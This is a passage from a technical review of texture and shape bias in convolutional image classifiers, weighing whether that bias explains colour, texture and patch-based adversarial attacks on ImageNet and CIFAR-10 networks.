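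The shuffle result is weaker evidence that the network uses "shape" in the usual sense. Contours that fit inside a 37-pixel square survive the shuffle. Since the 3 by 3 grid did little damage, the shuffle probably hurts accuracy by breaking up structure that fits in a 75-pixel square but not in a 37-pixel one, such as an eye with the fur around it or a section of a wheel. Burgert and colleagues call this local shape. Much of the same material counts as texture in the cue-conflict images, so "ResNet-50 relies on local shape" and "ResNet-50 prefers texture to overall shape" can both be true of the same behaviour. Burgert and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest that the cue-conflict results may have reflected reliance on local shape.

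Shuffling also adds seams that were not in the photograph. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet-50 to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. The lines do considerable harm, but moving the squares causes most of the damage.

Even that does not prove that the network was using the arrangement of parts. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches ignores arrangement completely, but it would probably do badly as well. In an image made of shuffled 37-pixel squares, only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie within a single square. The rest cross a seam and mix unrelated material.

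*The Shape of Events* (2026) instead treats shuffling as a test of large-scale shape, because each square keeps its local texture. In its results, a network that had acquired shape bias from Stylized-ImageNet lost accuracy under shuffling at about the same rate as an ordinary one. Training can thus change which cue a network follows when cues conflict while leaving the effect of shuffling about the same, as one would expect if the two tests measure different things.

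### Equal damage to shape and texture

The comparison of 80% to 28% is also uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling destroys more of the information that separates categories.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to correct for this. Its authors describe every image with a fixed set of handcrafted features, which involve no trained network. They then calculate how well these features separate the 16 categories:

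$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

The damage is 0 if an alteration leaves the categories as distinct as before, and 0.5 if it halves $J$. The researchers weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with a smooth warping of the image, which avoids seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

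The correction also has weaknesses. The blur used to remove texture also reduced one of the paper's two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. The damage score depends on handcrafted features, which may miss information that a trained network uses. The calculation also fits a space of up to 512 dimensions to only 800 images, so some of the separation between categories could come from chance patterns in those images. Still, the result shows that the ranking of shape and texture depends on which alterations one chooses and how strongly one applies them, so neither ranking is settled.

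### Ratios, restricted answers and a different measure

Kim and colleagues accept the aim of the cue-conflict test but think its images and its score are unreliable. Some images have a strong texture and an almost invisible shape, such as a keyboard hidden under elephant skin, and others have the opposite problem. Style transfer offers no way to make the two cues equally strong.

They object that the score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the network recognises either cue. A network that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that matches them on 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, though it recognises each cue ten times as often.

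They also object to restricting the answers to 16 categories. If a network's top three classes are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". The restriction matters little for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 22% with restricted answers and 19% with all 1,000 classes. It matters more for some unusual networks, one of which had a shape bias of 69% with restricted answers and 86% with all classes.

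Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately instead of putting two in conflict. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, with 300 images of each. The shape images are white contours on black. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object, with no outline. People identified the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time, with agreement scores of 0.98 and 0.80. These figures are much better than those for the cue-conflict images, although naming one clean cue is also easier than naming two mixed ones.

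The score uses the rank of the correct class among all 1,000:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of the correct class in the network's list for image $i$. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Kim and colleagues calculate this separately for shape and texture, so a network can score high on both or low on both.

The new scores change the order of the networks considerably. In the table, shape bias is measured on the original images with restricted answers. Adversarial training means training on images with small changes chosen to mislead the network.

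| Network | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, one modern recipe | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, SIN and ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Shape-ResNet | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

AlexNet has more than twice the shape bias of VGG-16 but is worse at recognising shapes. The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias in the table, yet its shape sensitivity is below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias seems to be high because the network became much worse at following texture in the cue-conflict images. The modern recipe greatly improved recognition of shapes, while shape bias fell slightly.

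The table also gives two values missing from Geirhos and colleagues' paper. Shape-ResNet has almost the same shape bias as an ordinary ResNet-50, which confirms that fine-tuning on ImageNet restored its texture bias. However, its shape sensitivity remained higher, at 0.68 against 0.56. It still recognises shapes better than the ordinary network does, but it doesn't favour shape when shape and texture conflict.

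The measures also give different results for larger models. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. All three showed a statistically significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one did on the cue-conflict images.

REFINED-BIAS measures what a network can recognise from one cue alone, on images that look nothing like photographs, so it does not measure reliance either. Shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so a network could have a higher texture score because strawberries are easier to recognise than hourglasses. The validation is somewhat circular too, because Kim and colleagues decided in advance which training methods ought to increase the preference for shape, then took agreement with those expectations as evidence that their test works. Burgert and colleagues' measure fails by this standard, but the standard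 assumes, for example, that adversarial training should have no effect on the preference. A more convincing check is that BagNets, which can't detect large shapes, have very low shape sensitivity (0.05 with 9-pixel patches and 0.24 with 33-pixel patches).

### Is texture bias built into convolution?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, defends a stronger form of the original claim. Kayyam argues that convolutional networks without feedback connections will remain biased towards texture whatever their training data, because each filter covers only a small region and pooling discards the exact spatial relations that define an object's shape. In Kayyam's view, more data or cleverer image alterations might change a network's answers but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias would return on unfamiliar images.

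Kayyam agrees that the textured backgrounds in the cue-conflict images are a flaw, and adds that Burgert and colleagues' alterations leave too much of each cue intact. To avoid both problems, Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on simple images, 28 pixels wide, of striped squares and dotted circles. The shapes varied randomly in size and position on a plain background, and either the outline or the pattern was enough to tell them apart. All the networks did this almost perfectly, but when Kayyam swapped the patterns, they classified the images by pattern rather than outline. They also did better with only the pattern than with only the outline, so testing preference and suppressing cues led to the same conclusion here.

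This experiment is useful because it keeps the texture inside the object, a condition in which Wolff and Wolff found that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 mostly follows shape. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, which has no convolutional filters or pooling, and both did better with pattern-only images than with outline-only images too. The cause is therefore more likely to lie in the task or in how networks learn than in convolution.

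Wolff and Wolff trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on artificial images that paired simple shapes, colours and textures. The network preferred cues that occupied more pixels. When they matched cues for size, it had no consistent preference for shape, colour or texture. Making a cue more variable, or less reliably linked to its class, also reduced the preference for it. A striped square has many more pixels of stripes than of outline, so pixel count could explain Kayyam's result without any reference to architecture.

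Experiments on larger networks also count against the strong claim. The large-letter experiment of Hermann and colleagues and the training on Stylized-ImageNet showed that the same architecture can learn to rely on overall shape. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained on medical images.

Kayyam reasonably answers some of this in the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that apparent shape bias usually reflects sensitivity to local fragments and not an understanding of how an object's parts fit together. The shuffling result for the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet fits this view, since a network that understood overall shape should presumably lose more accuracy than an ordinary one when the picture is scrambled. Kayyam may well be right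 that convolutional networks are poor at representing global shape, but it does not follow that they must prefer texture whenever the two cues disagree. Kayyam also tried an architectural remedy, a network in which few units are active at once. It followed shape more often on the squares and circles but did no better on textured digits and clothing.

### The claim that an explanation of attacks can use

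An attack on colour or texture usually leaves the outline intact and adds misleading information to the surface. The cues then conflict, so preference matters more than reliance. A network can keep 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs and still misclassify an image whose surface suggests another class. Reliance would matter more if the attacker only erased the texture.

The evidence suggests only that ordinary ImageNet-trained convolutional networks often follow surface appearance when it conflicts with overall shape, especially when it fills most of the picture. "Surface appearance" here includes colour and the contours of small parts, because the cue-conflict images don't separate these from texture. A white background was enough to make ResNet-50 follow shape two times out of three, so an explanation of attacks can't rest on the networks being blind to shape. A higher shape bias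 also doesn't prove that a network recognises shapes better.

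## Why would texture bias make a network vulnerable, and what should we then observe?

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, calls texture bias perhaps the main reason that convolutional networks are susceptible to adversarial examples. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, blames it for severe losses of accuracy. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, more cautiously describe its link to adversarial attacks as a hypothesis.

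Part of the evidence is an association between weaker texture preference and robustness. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) cites findings that adversarially trained networks prefer texture less than ordinary ones do, and that networks trained on stylized images cope better with distortion. But either kind of training changes a network in many ways, so the association could hold even if texture preference did not affect robustness. Testing the explanation requires specifying how the preference would lead to errors.

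### The argument and its hidden assumptions

The argument has three premises:

1. The network gives texture more weight than shape.
2. The attack changes texture and leaves shape alone.
3. People give shape more weight than texture.

Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack changes the network's answer but not a person's. They relied on people's preference for shape when they designed it, but they did not attribute its success to texture bias in networks. They cited an earlier study that found a shape bias in ImageNet networks too.

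The cue-conflict results support the premise about networks, provided that "texture" includes colour and small contours. However, the conclusion depends on how much texture contributes relative to all the evidence for the true class, not just shape. A network might classify every cue-conflict image by its texture and still recognise a cow with an altered hide, because the meadow around it is also evidence for "cow".

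The premise about attacks is only roughly true. Hosseini and Poovendran keep each pixel's value fixed to preserve the object's structure. But value is the largest of the red, green and blue components, not how bright the pixel looks. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum value, though yellow looks much brighter. A shift in hue can therefore weaken or strengthen the contrast along an outline. The texture attack of Bhattad and colleagues also adjusts the image directly to raise the target class's score. It succeeds even when the texture comes from a randomly chosen image, so the target class's texture can't fully explain why the attack works.

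An attack can change how a network represents an outline internally without changing the outline in the picture. Borji found that small perturbations barely change the edges found by the Canny method, a standard edge detector. Borji then trained a classifier on edge maps from a different detector, itself a neural network, and attacked the detector and classifier together. Changing each colour value by at most 8/255 fooled this classifier completely, even though it used only edges. A classifier that used Canny edges still classified most of the same altered images correctly. So relying on shape protects a network only if the attacker can't corrupt the features it uses to detect shape.

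The premise about people is also open to question. Hosseini and Poovendran base it on research into how people name new objects, whereas the attacks alter pictures of familiar ones. Fazlija and colleagues report that one attack, which uses an image generator, produces entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, so people may misname some of those too. When people do name an altered object correctly, shape may not be the reason. Having seen familiar objects in coloured light and odd materials might help them just as much.

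### A linear example

A toy classifier shows what the argument does and does not establish. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the score for the true class is

$$S = w_s s + w_t t + w_c c$$

where $s$, $t$ and $c$ are the shape, texture and colour cues and the $w$'s are their weights. In an ordinary photograph each cue equals +1. A cue of −1 points equally strongly to a wrong class, and a negative score is an error.

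| Weights (shape, texture, colour) | Change to the image | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1 | Texture reversed to −1 | −1 | Error |
| 3, 1, 1 | Texture reversed to −1 | +3 | Correct |
| 3, 1, 1 | Texture driven to −5 | −1 | Error |
| 2, 1, 4 | Texture reversed to −1, colour neutral at 0 | +1 | Correct |
| 2, 1, 4 | Colour reversed to −1 | −1 | Error |

With weights of 1 on shape, 3 on texture and 1 on colour, texture outweighs shape, so reversing texture is enough to cause an error, as the argument predicts. Swapping the weights on shape and texture prevents this error, but only while the texture cue stays near its natural strength. Nothing in an optimiser's objective keeps the cue there, and if the optimiser can push texture to −5, the shape-biased classifier fails as well. It also fails if the attacker lowers texture and colour to −2 each, since 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

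The extra weight on shape can still help. To bring the score to zero by changing one cue, an attacker must change that cue by the original score divided by the cue's weight. Both of these classifiers start with a score of 5, so texture has to move by about 1.7 in the texture-biased one and by 5, three times as far, in the shape-biased one. This difference protects the shape-biased classifier only if something limits how much the attacker can change the texture, such as the need to keep the object recognisable. A preference measured at natural cue strengths is little evidence of whether such a limit applies.

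An attacker may be able to influence a network's prediction a great deal by changing texture. Texture covers far more pixels than outline does, which Borji considers a big opportunity for attackers. Networks can also classify texture alone with high confidence. When Hoak and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 about 363,000 texture images, it assigned more than 25,000 of them to an object class with over 96% confidence.

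The classifier with weights of 2, 1 and 4 follows shape over texture when colour is neutral, as in a greyscale test, but recolouring the object is enough to fool it. It would look texture-biased on the original cue-conflict images, because style transfer brings in the other class's colours along with its texture, and 2 − 1 − 4 = −3. A shape bias score therefore either leaves out colour or mixes its effect with that of texture, depending on the images. Either way, it doesn't measure how well a network would withstand a colour attack.

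Real networks combine features in nonlinear ways, and the weight on one cue can depend on another, so the example's three separate cues with fixed weights are a simplification. The example shows only that a network can prefer shape and still be easy to fool by changing the surface.

### Four predictions

If texture bias does explain the vulnerability, four things should follow.

1. **Errors should follow the surface.** The wrong answer should be a class whose usual texture or colour resembles that of the altered image. Scattered errors would suggest instead that the image merely looked unfamiliar to the network. To test this, one has to identify the texture without relying on the network's answer. Hoak and colleagues report that up to 60% of a set of unaltered but misleading photographs had the texture typical of the predicted class and not that of the true class. However, they identified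 each texture from the network's own output, so some of this agreement is built in. (In a separate check, people choosing among four textures agreed with the method 61% of the time.)

2. **Of two equally accurate networks, the one with more shape bias should be harder to fool.** Ideally the two would differ in nothing else. This is hard to arrange, because most ways of increasing shape bias also change the network's accuracy or the variety of its training images. The source of the shape bias may matter too: *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) cites a study in which training on edge maps increased shape bias without improving robustness.

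3. **The advantage should be larger against texture attacks than against colour attacks.** Moving weight from texture to shape leaves the weight on colour where it was. This prediction is less clear for networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, because the random paintings make colour as unreliable as texture. Such a network might resist both kinds of attack.

4. **The advantage should persist in white-box attacks.** In a transfer attack, a shape-biased network may do well only because it differs from the surrogate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, add a step to their attack specifically to stop the images from overfitting to the surrogate. A white-box attack removes this problem but creates another. If it fools every network nearly 100% of the time, the success rate can't show that one of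 them was harder to fool. The comparison then has to limit the attacker, or measure how far the image had to change.

### The rival account: fragile features of any kind

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation that gives texture no special role. Classifiers are trained to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. Training doesn't favour a tail or a pair of ears over other patterns that predict the label equally well. Some of these patterns are easy to reverse, and attacks exploit them.

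They define this precisely for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ assigns a number to each image, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change the attacker can make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

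Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. A fragile feature (Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-robust") meets the first condition but not the second. The classifier adds up weighted features, as in the linear example.

Whether a feature is fragile depends on $\Delta$. If the attacker can change each colour value by at most 4/255, an object's average colour hardly changes, so average colour is a robust feature, but it becomes fragile if the attacker can shift every hue. Texture bias could therefore be a special case of this account, in which the features that a particular attack can reverse happen to be textures.

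The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn to give wrong answers. The new network still got 43.7% right, when guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify objects in normal photographs.

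This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but later work suggests they are less fundamental. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images built to contain mainly fragile features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels kept 65% of the accuracy it would have had with ordinary images. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, kept only 14% with fragile features but 86% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

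The preference for texture seems to depend less on how a network is trained, since Hermann and colleagues found that ResNet-50 still mostly followed texture after learning without labels. This gives some reason to doubt that the fragile features in these experiments are simply textures, although the studies used different images and measures.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked with small perturbations, so their results do not show that colour and texture attacks exploit fragile features. A comparable test would recolour images until a network misclassifies them, label each image with the class the network wrongly chose, and train a new network on them. If the new network could then recognise ordinary photographs, the altered colours would have to carry real information about those classes.

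The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for networks that have come to prefer shape. If texture bias is the cause, these networks should be harder to fool. If fragile features are the cause, they should be harder to fool only to the extent that they have stopped using features the attack can reverse, and some of their shape features may be fragile too, as in Borji's edge classifier. Adversarially trained networks may be robust for reasons other than shape. They score high on shape bias, but *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* reports that their hidden neurons detect low-level features and are not strongly biased towards either shape or texture. Their shape bias could be a by-product of losing the features that small perturbations reverse.

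The accounts also make different predictions about transfer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an attack transfers when two networks have learned similar fragile features. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. On this view, a network trained on stylized images could resist attacks computed on an ordinary network and still be as vulnerable as that network when attacked directly. The texture-bias account predicts that it would resist both kinds of attack better than an ordinary network.

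Finally, if fragility depends on $\Delta$, training against one kind of change won't necessarily help against another. Hosseini and Poovendran's results on CIFAR-10 fit this. Their colour attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16 to 5.7% and that of a network trained against small perturbations to 8.4%, but a VGG-16 trained on colour-shifted images was still 69.1% accurate. These results favour the fragile-feature account only slightly, because they concern colour, and a preference for shape over texture predicts least about colour. Other explanations are also possible, since Ilyas and colleagues note that some adversarial examples do not exploit useful features at all.

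## How do colour and texture attacks work, and do the errors follow the wrong class's colour or texture?

If texture bias explains why colour and texture attacks work, the classifier should mistake an altered image for a class that usually has the new colour or texture. Untargeted attacks would test this best, because the attacker doesn't choose the wrong class. Targeted attacks have to be judged by what they need to add to the image. The explanation would fit if they need to add the target class's usual colours or texture. It would fit less well if unrelated textures worked equally well, or if people could barely see the change.

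### Random shifts of hue and saturation

The attack of Hosseini and Poovendran needs only the classifier's answers, not its parameters. It describes each pixel by its hue $H$, saturation $S$ and value $V$, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It then shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation of every pixel by another:

$$H^* = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S^* = \text{clip}(S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad V^* = V$$

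Hue wraps around because it is a position on the colour wheel, while saturation stops at 0 (grey) and 1 (fully vivid). The attack draws $\delta_H$ at random from the whole wheel. It draws $\delta_S$ from a range that starts at zero and widens with each try, so it tends to find mild changes in saturation first. It stops when the classifier misclassifies the picture, or after 1,000 tries. Using the same shift for every pixel keeps the picture smooth, whereas separate random shifts would look like noise.

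This attack cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%, mostly by searching for a recolouring of each image that the network gets wrong. Almost every image has one, but a typical recolouring does only modest harm. A single random shift in hue fooled the network on just over 14% of images, and some of these may be images it already got wrong, since its error on unaltered images was 6.4%.

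Hosseini and Poovendran don't report which classes the recoloured images ended up in, so their untargeted results can't show whether the errors followed colour. When they targeted a particular wrong class, they reached it 35.4% of the time. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so recolouring could move an image into about three of them.

When Bhattad and colleagues tried the same method on ImageNet, its targeted success rate was only 1.2%. This low rate doesn't show that ImageNet networks ignore colour, because each photograph has 999 wrong classes that could be the target. If the chosen targets were about as easy to reach as the other classes, a photograph could on average be recoloured to give about 12 different wrong answers (1.2% of 999).

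The attacker has little control over the resulting colours, because the attack rotates every hue by the same angle. It can change a red bus on green grass into a blue bus on red grass, but not into a blue bus on green grass, so it can reproduce the colours of a chosen class only by chance.

### Missing colours and wrong colours

Changing colours can greatly reduce accuracy, even though an ordinary ResNet-50 loses little accuracy on greyscale photographs. One reason is that a wrong colour is worse than no colour. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) compared networks on objects in their usual colours, in greyscale and in unusual colours. Accuracy was highest with the usual colours and lowest with the unusual ones. People show the same order, but the differences were much larger in the networks. If the only problem were losing the information that colour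 normally provides, greyscale and wrong colours should have reduced accuracy about equally. The extra loss suggests that a wrong colour counts as evidence for another class, as the explanation requires.

The drop in accuracy also varies widely between classes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), converting ImageNet photographs to greyscale reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by 67 percentage points on dishes, 60 on fruits and 43 on vegetables. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on wheeled vehicles and did not fall on seats or electronic equipment. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used a harsher test, swapping the colour channels of photographs that a network had classified correctly. The network then recognised none of the redbones (a reddish-brown breed of dog), none of the potpies and 1.4% of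 the oranges. Zebras and electric fans were among the least affected classes.

If colour attacks work by exploiting these associations between colour and class, they should succeed far more easily on an orange than on an electric fan. Neither Hosseini and Poovendran nor Bhattad and colleagues report success rates for each original class, which would test this prediction.

The greyscale errors only partly fit the explanation. The network confused food mainly with tableware, cookware, coverings, containers, fungi and fish. Food might well resemble a fungus in greyscale. But the confusions with tableware and cookware suggest that, without colour, the network often named something else in the photograph, such as the plate.

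### Recolouring aimed at a chosen class

Bhattad and colleagues gave the attacker much finer control by using a colourisation network, which adds plausible colours to greyscale photographs. The network takes the lightness of each pixel and, optionally, the correct colours at a few points as hints. Their attack, cAdv, keeps the lightness and searches for colours that make the classifier output the target class. Lightness is close to how bright a pixel looks to people, so keeping it preserves outlines better than keeping the value does.

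In the looser version of cAdv, the attacker adjusts the colourisation network's own parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M; \theta)),\, t\big)$$

Here $C$ is the colourisation network, $X_L$ is the lightness, $X_{ab}$ and $M$ are the colours and positions of the hints, and $F$ is the classifier. The loss $J$ shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class $t$. The formula has no term for realistic colours, and the results look unnatural.

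In the stricter version, the attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts only the hints and their positions. The attack starts with 50 hints copied from the regions of the original photograph where the colourisation network is most certain of the colour. These hints limit changes to things with a predictable colour, such as a road, but leave more room to recolour things that could be any colour, such as an umbrella.

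With these settings, the stricter version reached the target class on at least 99.8% of images in white-box attacks on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. Online workers picked the recoloured image as the realistic one almost half the time. However, the 600 pairs in the test came from 200 altered images and their 200 originals, so many pairs must have shown two different photographs, which made the recoloured image harder to identify. Workers also favoured certain subjects. They picked recoloured mergansers (a kind of duck) 65% of the time and recoloured photocopiers 30% of the time, and showed the same preference when the changes were tiny.

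The clearest evidence that errors follow colour comes from the looser version of the attack, without hints. When the target was "golf cart", the whole picture took on a green tint. When the target was "tench", a fish, the grey road in a photograph of a car turned blue, and ResNet-50 classified the picture as "tench" although the car was still clearly visible. The attack had no information about which colours go with which class and found them by following the classifier's score, so the classifier must associate those colours with those classes. Bhattad and colleagues report that the colours often matched the target class, but give only examples, not a count.

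However, these colours match the target objects' usual surroundings rather than the objects themselves. A tench is greenish brown, and Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the classifier took the blue for the sea. It probably took the green in the other picture for the grass around golf carts. These errors therefore don't show the classifier choosing one object's surface over another's shape. They fit better with Tartaglini and colleagues' suggestion that networks have trouble separating an object from its background.

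The match with the target's colours was also weaker in the stricter version, which produced the realistic images. In these images, the researchers noticed blobs of colour with no matching change in lightness. In photographs, colour usually changes at the edge of an object, where lightness changes too, so an ImageNet network has probably seen few such blobs. The attack may exploit this unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity alone would not make the network predict one chosen class out of 1,000, but an optimiser might be able to shape the blobs until the network predicts that class.

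If recoloured images fool a network because their colours resemble another class's, they should also fool other networks trained on the same photographs. About 30% of the images recoloured to fool ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121 or VGG-19, compared with 11% to 17% for two standard attacks that use small perturbations. Recolouring therefore seems to rely more than those attacks do on associations that networks share. But most of the recoloured images did not fool the other network, so much of the effect was specific to ResNet-50.

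### Adding texture from another image

Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack, tAdv, adjusts the pixels of a photograph to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{texture}} + \beta J$$

The texture term measures how far the photograph's Gram matrices are from those of a second image, the texture source. The researchers computed these matrices in VGG-19, using pairs of features from adjacent layers because this gave more natural results. The second term, $J$, is again the classifier's loss for the target class. Unlike style transfer, the attack has no term that preserves the layout. It stops after a few steps, before the new texture takes over the picture.

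The texture source makes little difference to the success rate. The table shows how often a white-box attack reached the target class.

| Texture source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any random image | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| Random image of the target class | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Image of the target class most similar to the photograph | 98.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

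The network therefore can't simply be classifying images by the added texture. But the success rates are all close to 100%, which could hide a difference in how hard the attacks are. Bhattad and colleagues judged by eye that random textures left more visible traces than textures from the target class, so a texture from the target class may let the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

Setting β to zero is a more informative test, because the attack then adds texture without using the classifier's loss. With α at 250, this attack reached the target class on 25.0% of images, compared with 99.9% when β was 0.0001. The 25% rate is far above chance, which suggests that texture alone is often enough, but that most of the successes depend on the classifier's loss.

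The published figures for β = 0 look unreliable. At the three higher values of α, they match the figures for β = 0.0001 to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. If they are correct, texture alone succeeded 96% to 99.6% of the time at those values. But when β is zero, α only multiplies the whole objective, so raising it from 250 to 500 should change little, yet the reported success rate rises from 25% to 99.6%.

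Other results suggest that tAdv works partly as an ordinary small perturbation. Bhattad and colleagues write that a "small or invisible change in the texture field" is enough to fool a classifier. They present this as a sign of texture's importance, but it also distinguishes the attack from the cue-conflict test, in which anyone can see the elephant skin on the cat. By L2 distance, the default tAdv attack changed images only about 1.5 times as much as the two standard attacks, though its largest change to a single pixel value was about four times theirs.

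JPEG compression provides a rough test of whether the texture attacks rely on visible texture. At the setting the researchers used, it removes fine detail but should leave visible texture largely intact. After compression, ResNet-50 still misclassified 33% of the images from the texture attack (tAdv), 43% of those from the colour attack (cAdv) and about 12% of those from the standard attacks. So about two-thirds of the texture attacks depended on detail that mild compression destroys. The other third still worked, a much higher share than for the standard attacks, and some of these may have relied on texture in the usual sense.

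The researchers also tested images made using ResNet-50 on two versions of ResNet-152, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, meaning trained to resist small perturbations. The ordinary version misclassified 10.9% of the tAdv images and the adversarially trained version 2.1%, almost as few as for the standard attacks. For cAdv the rates were 14.1% and 12.5%, so adversarial training barely helped against colour changes. We would expect the drop for tAdv if small perturbations caused many of the errors. But adversarially trained networks also tend to have a weaker preference for texture, so we would expect the same drop if texture bias explained the errors.

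### Pasting patches of texture

An attack avoids this problem if all its changes are visible. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) pasted small squares of texture onto photographs and left all other pixels alone. They used only the classifier's output scores.

They first built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each training image, they found the region that mattered most to VGG-19's answer, masked out the rest, and computed its Gram matrices. They grouped each class's matrices into 30 clusters and synthesised a texture from each cluster's average, as Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had done for single images.

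To attack a photograph, a program chooses one of the target class's textures, a square to cut from it, and a place to paste the square. It learns by trial and error which choices raise the target class's score. If one square isn't enough, it adds another. For comparison, Yang and colleagues used a similar program that pastes three single-colour rectangles and chooses their sizes, positions and colours. The table gives the results of targeted attacks on ResNet-50. A query is one request for the classifier's scores.

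| Patches | Target class reached | Share of image covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single-colour rectangles | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Up to ten textured squares, each 2% of the image | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| Up to ten textured squares, each 4% of the image | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| Up to ten textured squares, each 10% of the image | 100.0% | 15.4% | 3,747 |

Textured patches reached the target almost every time while covering less of the picture and needing fewer queries. This is the strongest evidence among the three kinds of attack that errors can follow texture. The patches come from a dictionary built with a different network, and the attacker can't fine-tune their pixels against ResNet-50. Training against small perturbations offered little protection. On a ResNet-152 trained this way, the 4% squares still reached the target 94.6% of the time, compared with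 38.3% for single-colour rectangles.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that single-colour patches only remove information, whereas a targeted attack has to add some. That seems broadly right, but it doesn't fully explain how three plain rectangles, with none of the target class's texture, produced that class out of 1,000 possible classes 25.9% of the time. The rectangles' colours and edges, or the parts of the photograph they left visible, must have made the classifier favour the target.

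The two attacks also differ in more than texture. The textured attack could use ten patches instead of three, and it had 30 textures to cut from. A closer control would paste the same number of patches from another class's dictionary and test whether the classifier still predicts the target class. This control matters because in tAdv, textures from unrelated images worked almost as well as the right ones.

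An attack can cause errors without texture, but it needs texture to choose which wrong class the model predicts. In untargeted attacks, three grey rectangles covering 6.6% of the image on average reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to zero. Textured squares covering 3.1% did about as well. The attack program puts patches where they do the most harm, so a textured patch may hide evidence for the true class as well as supply evidence for another.

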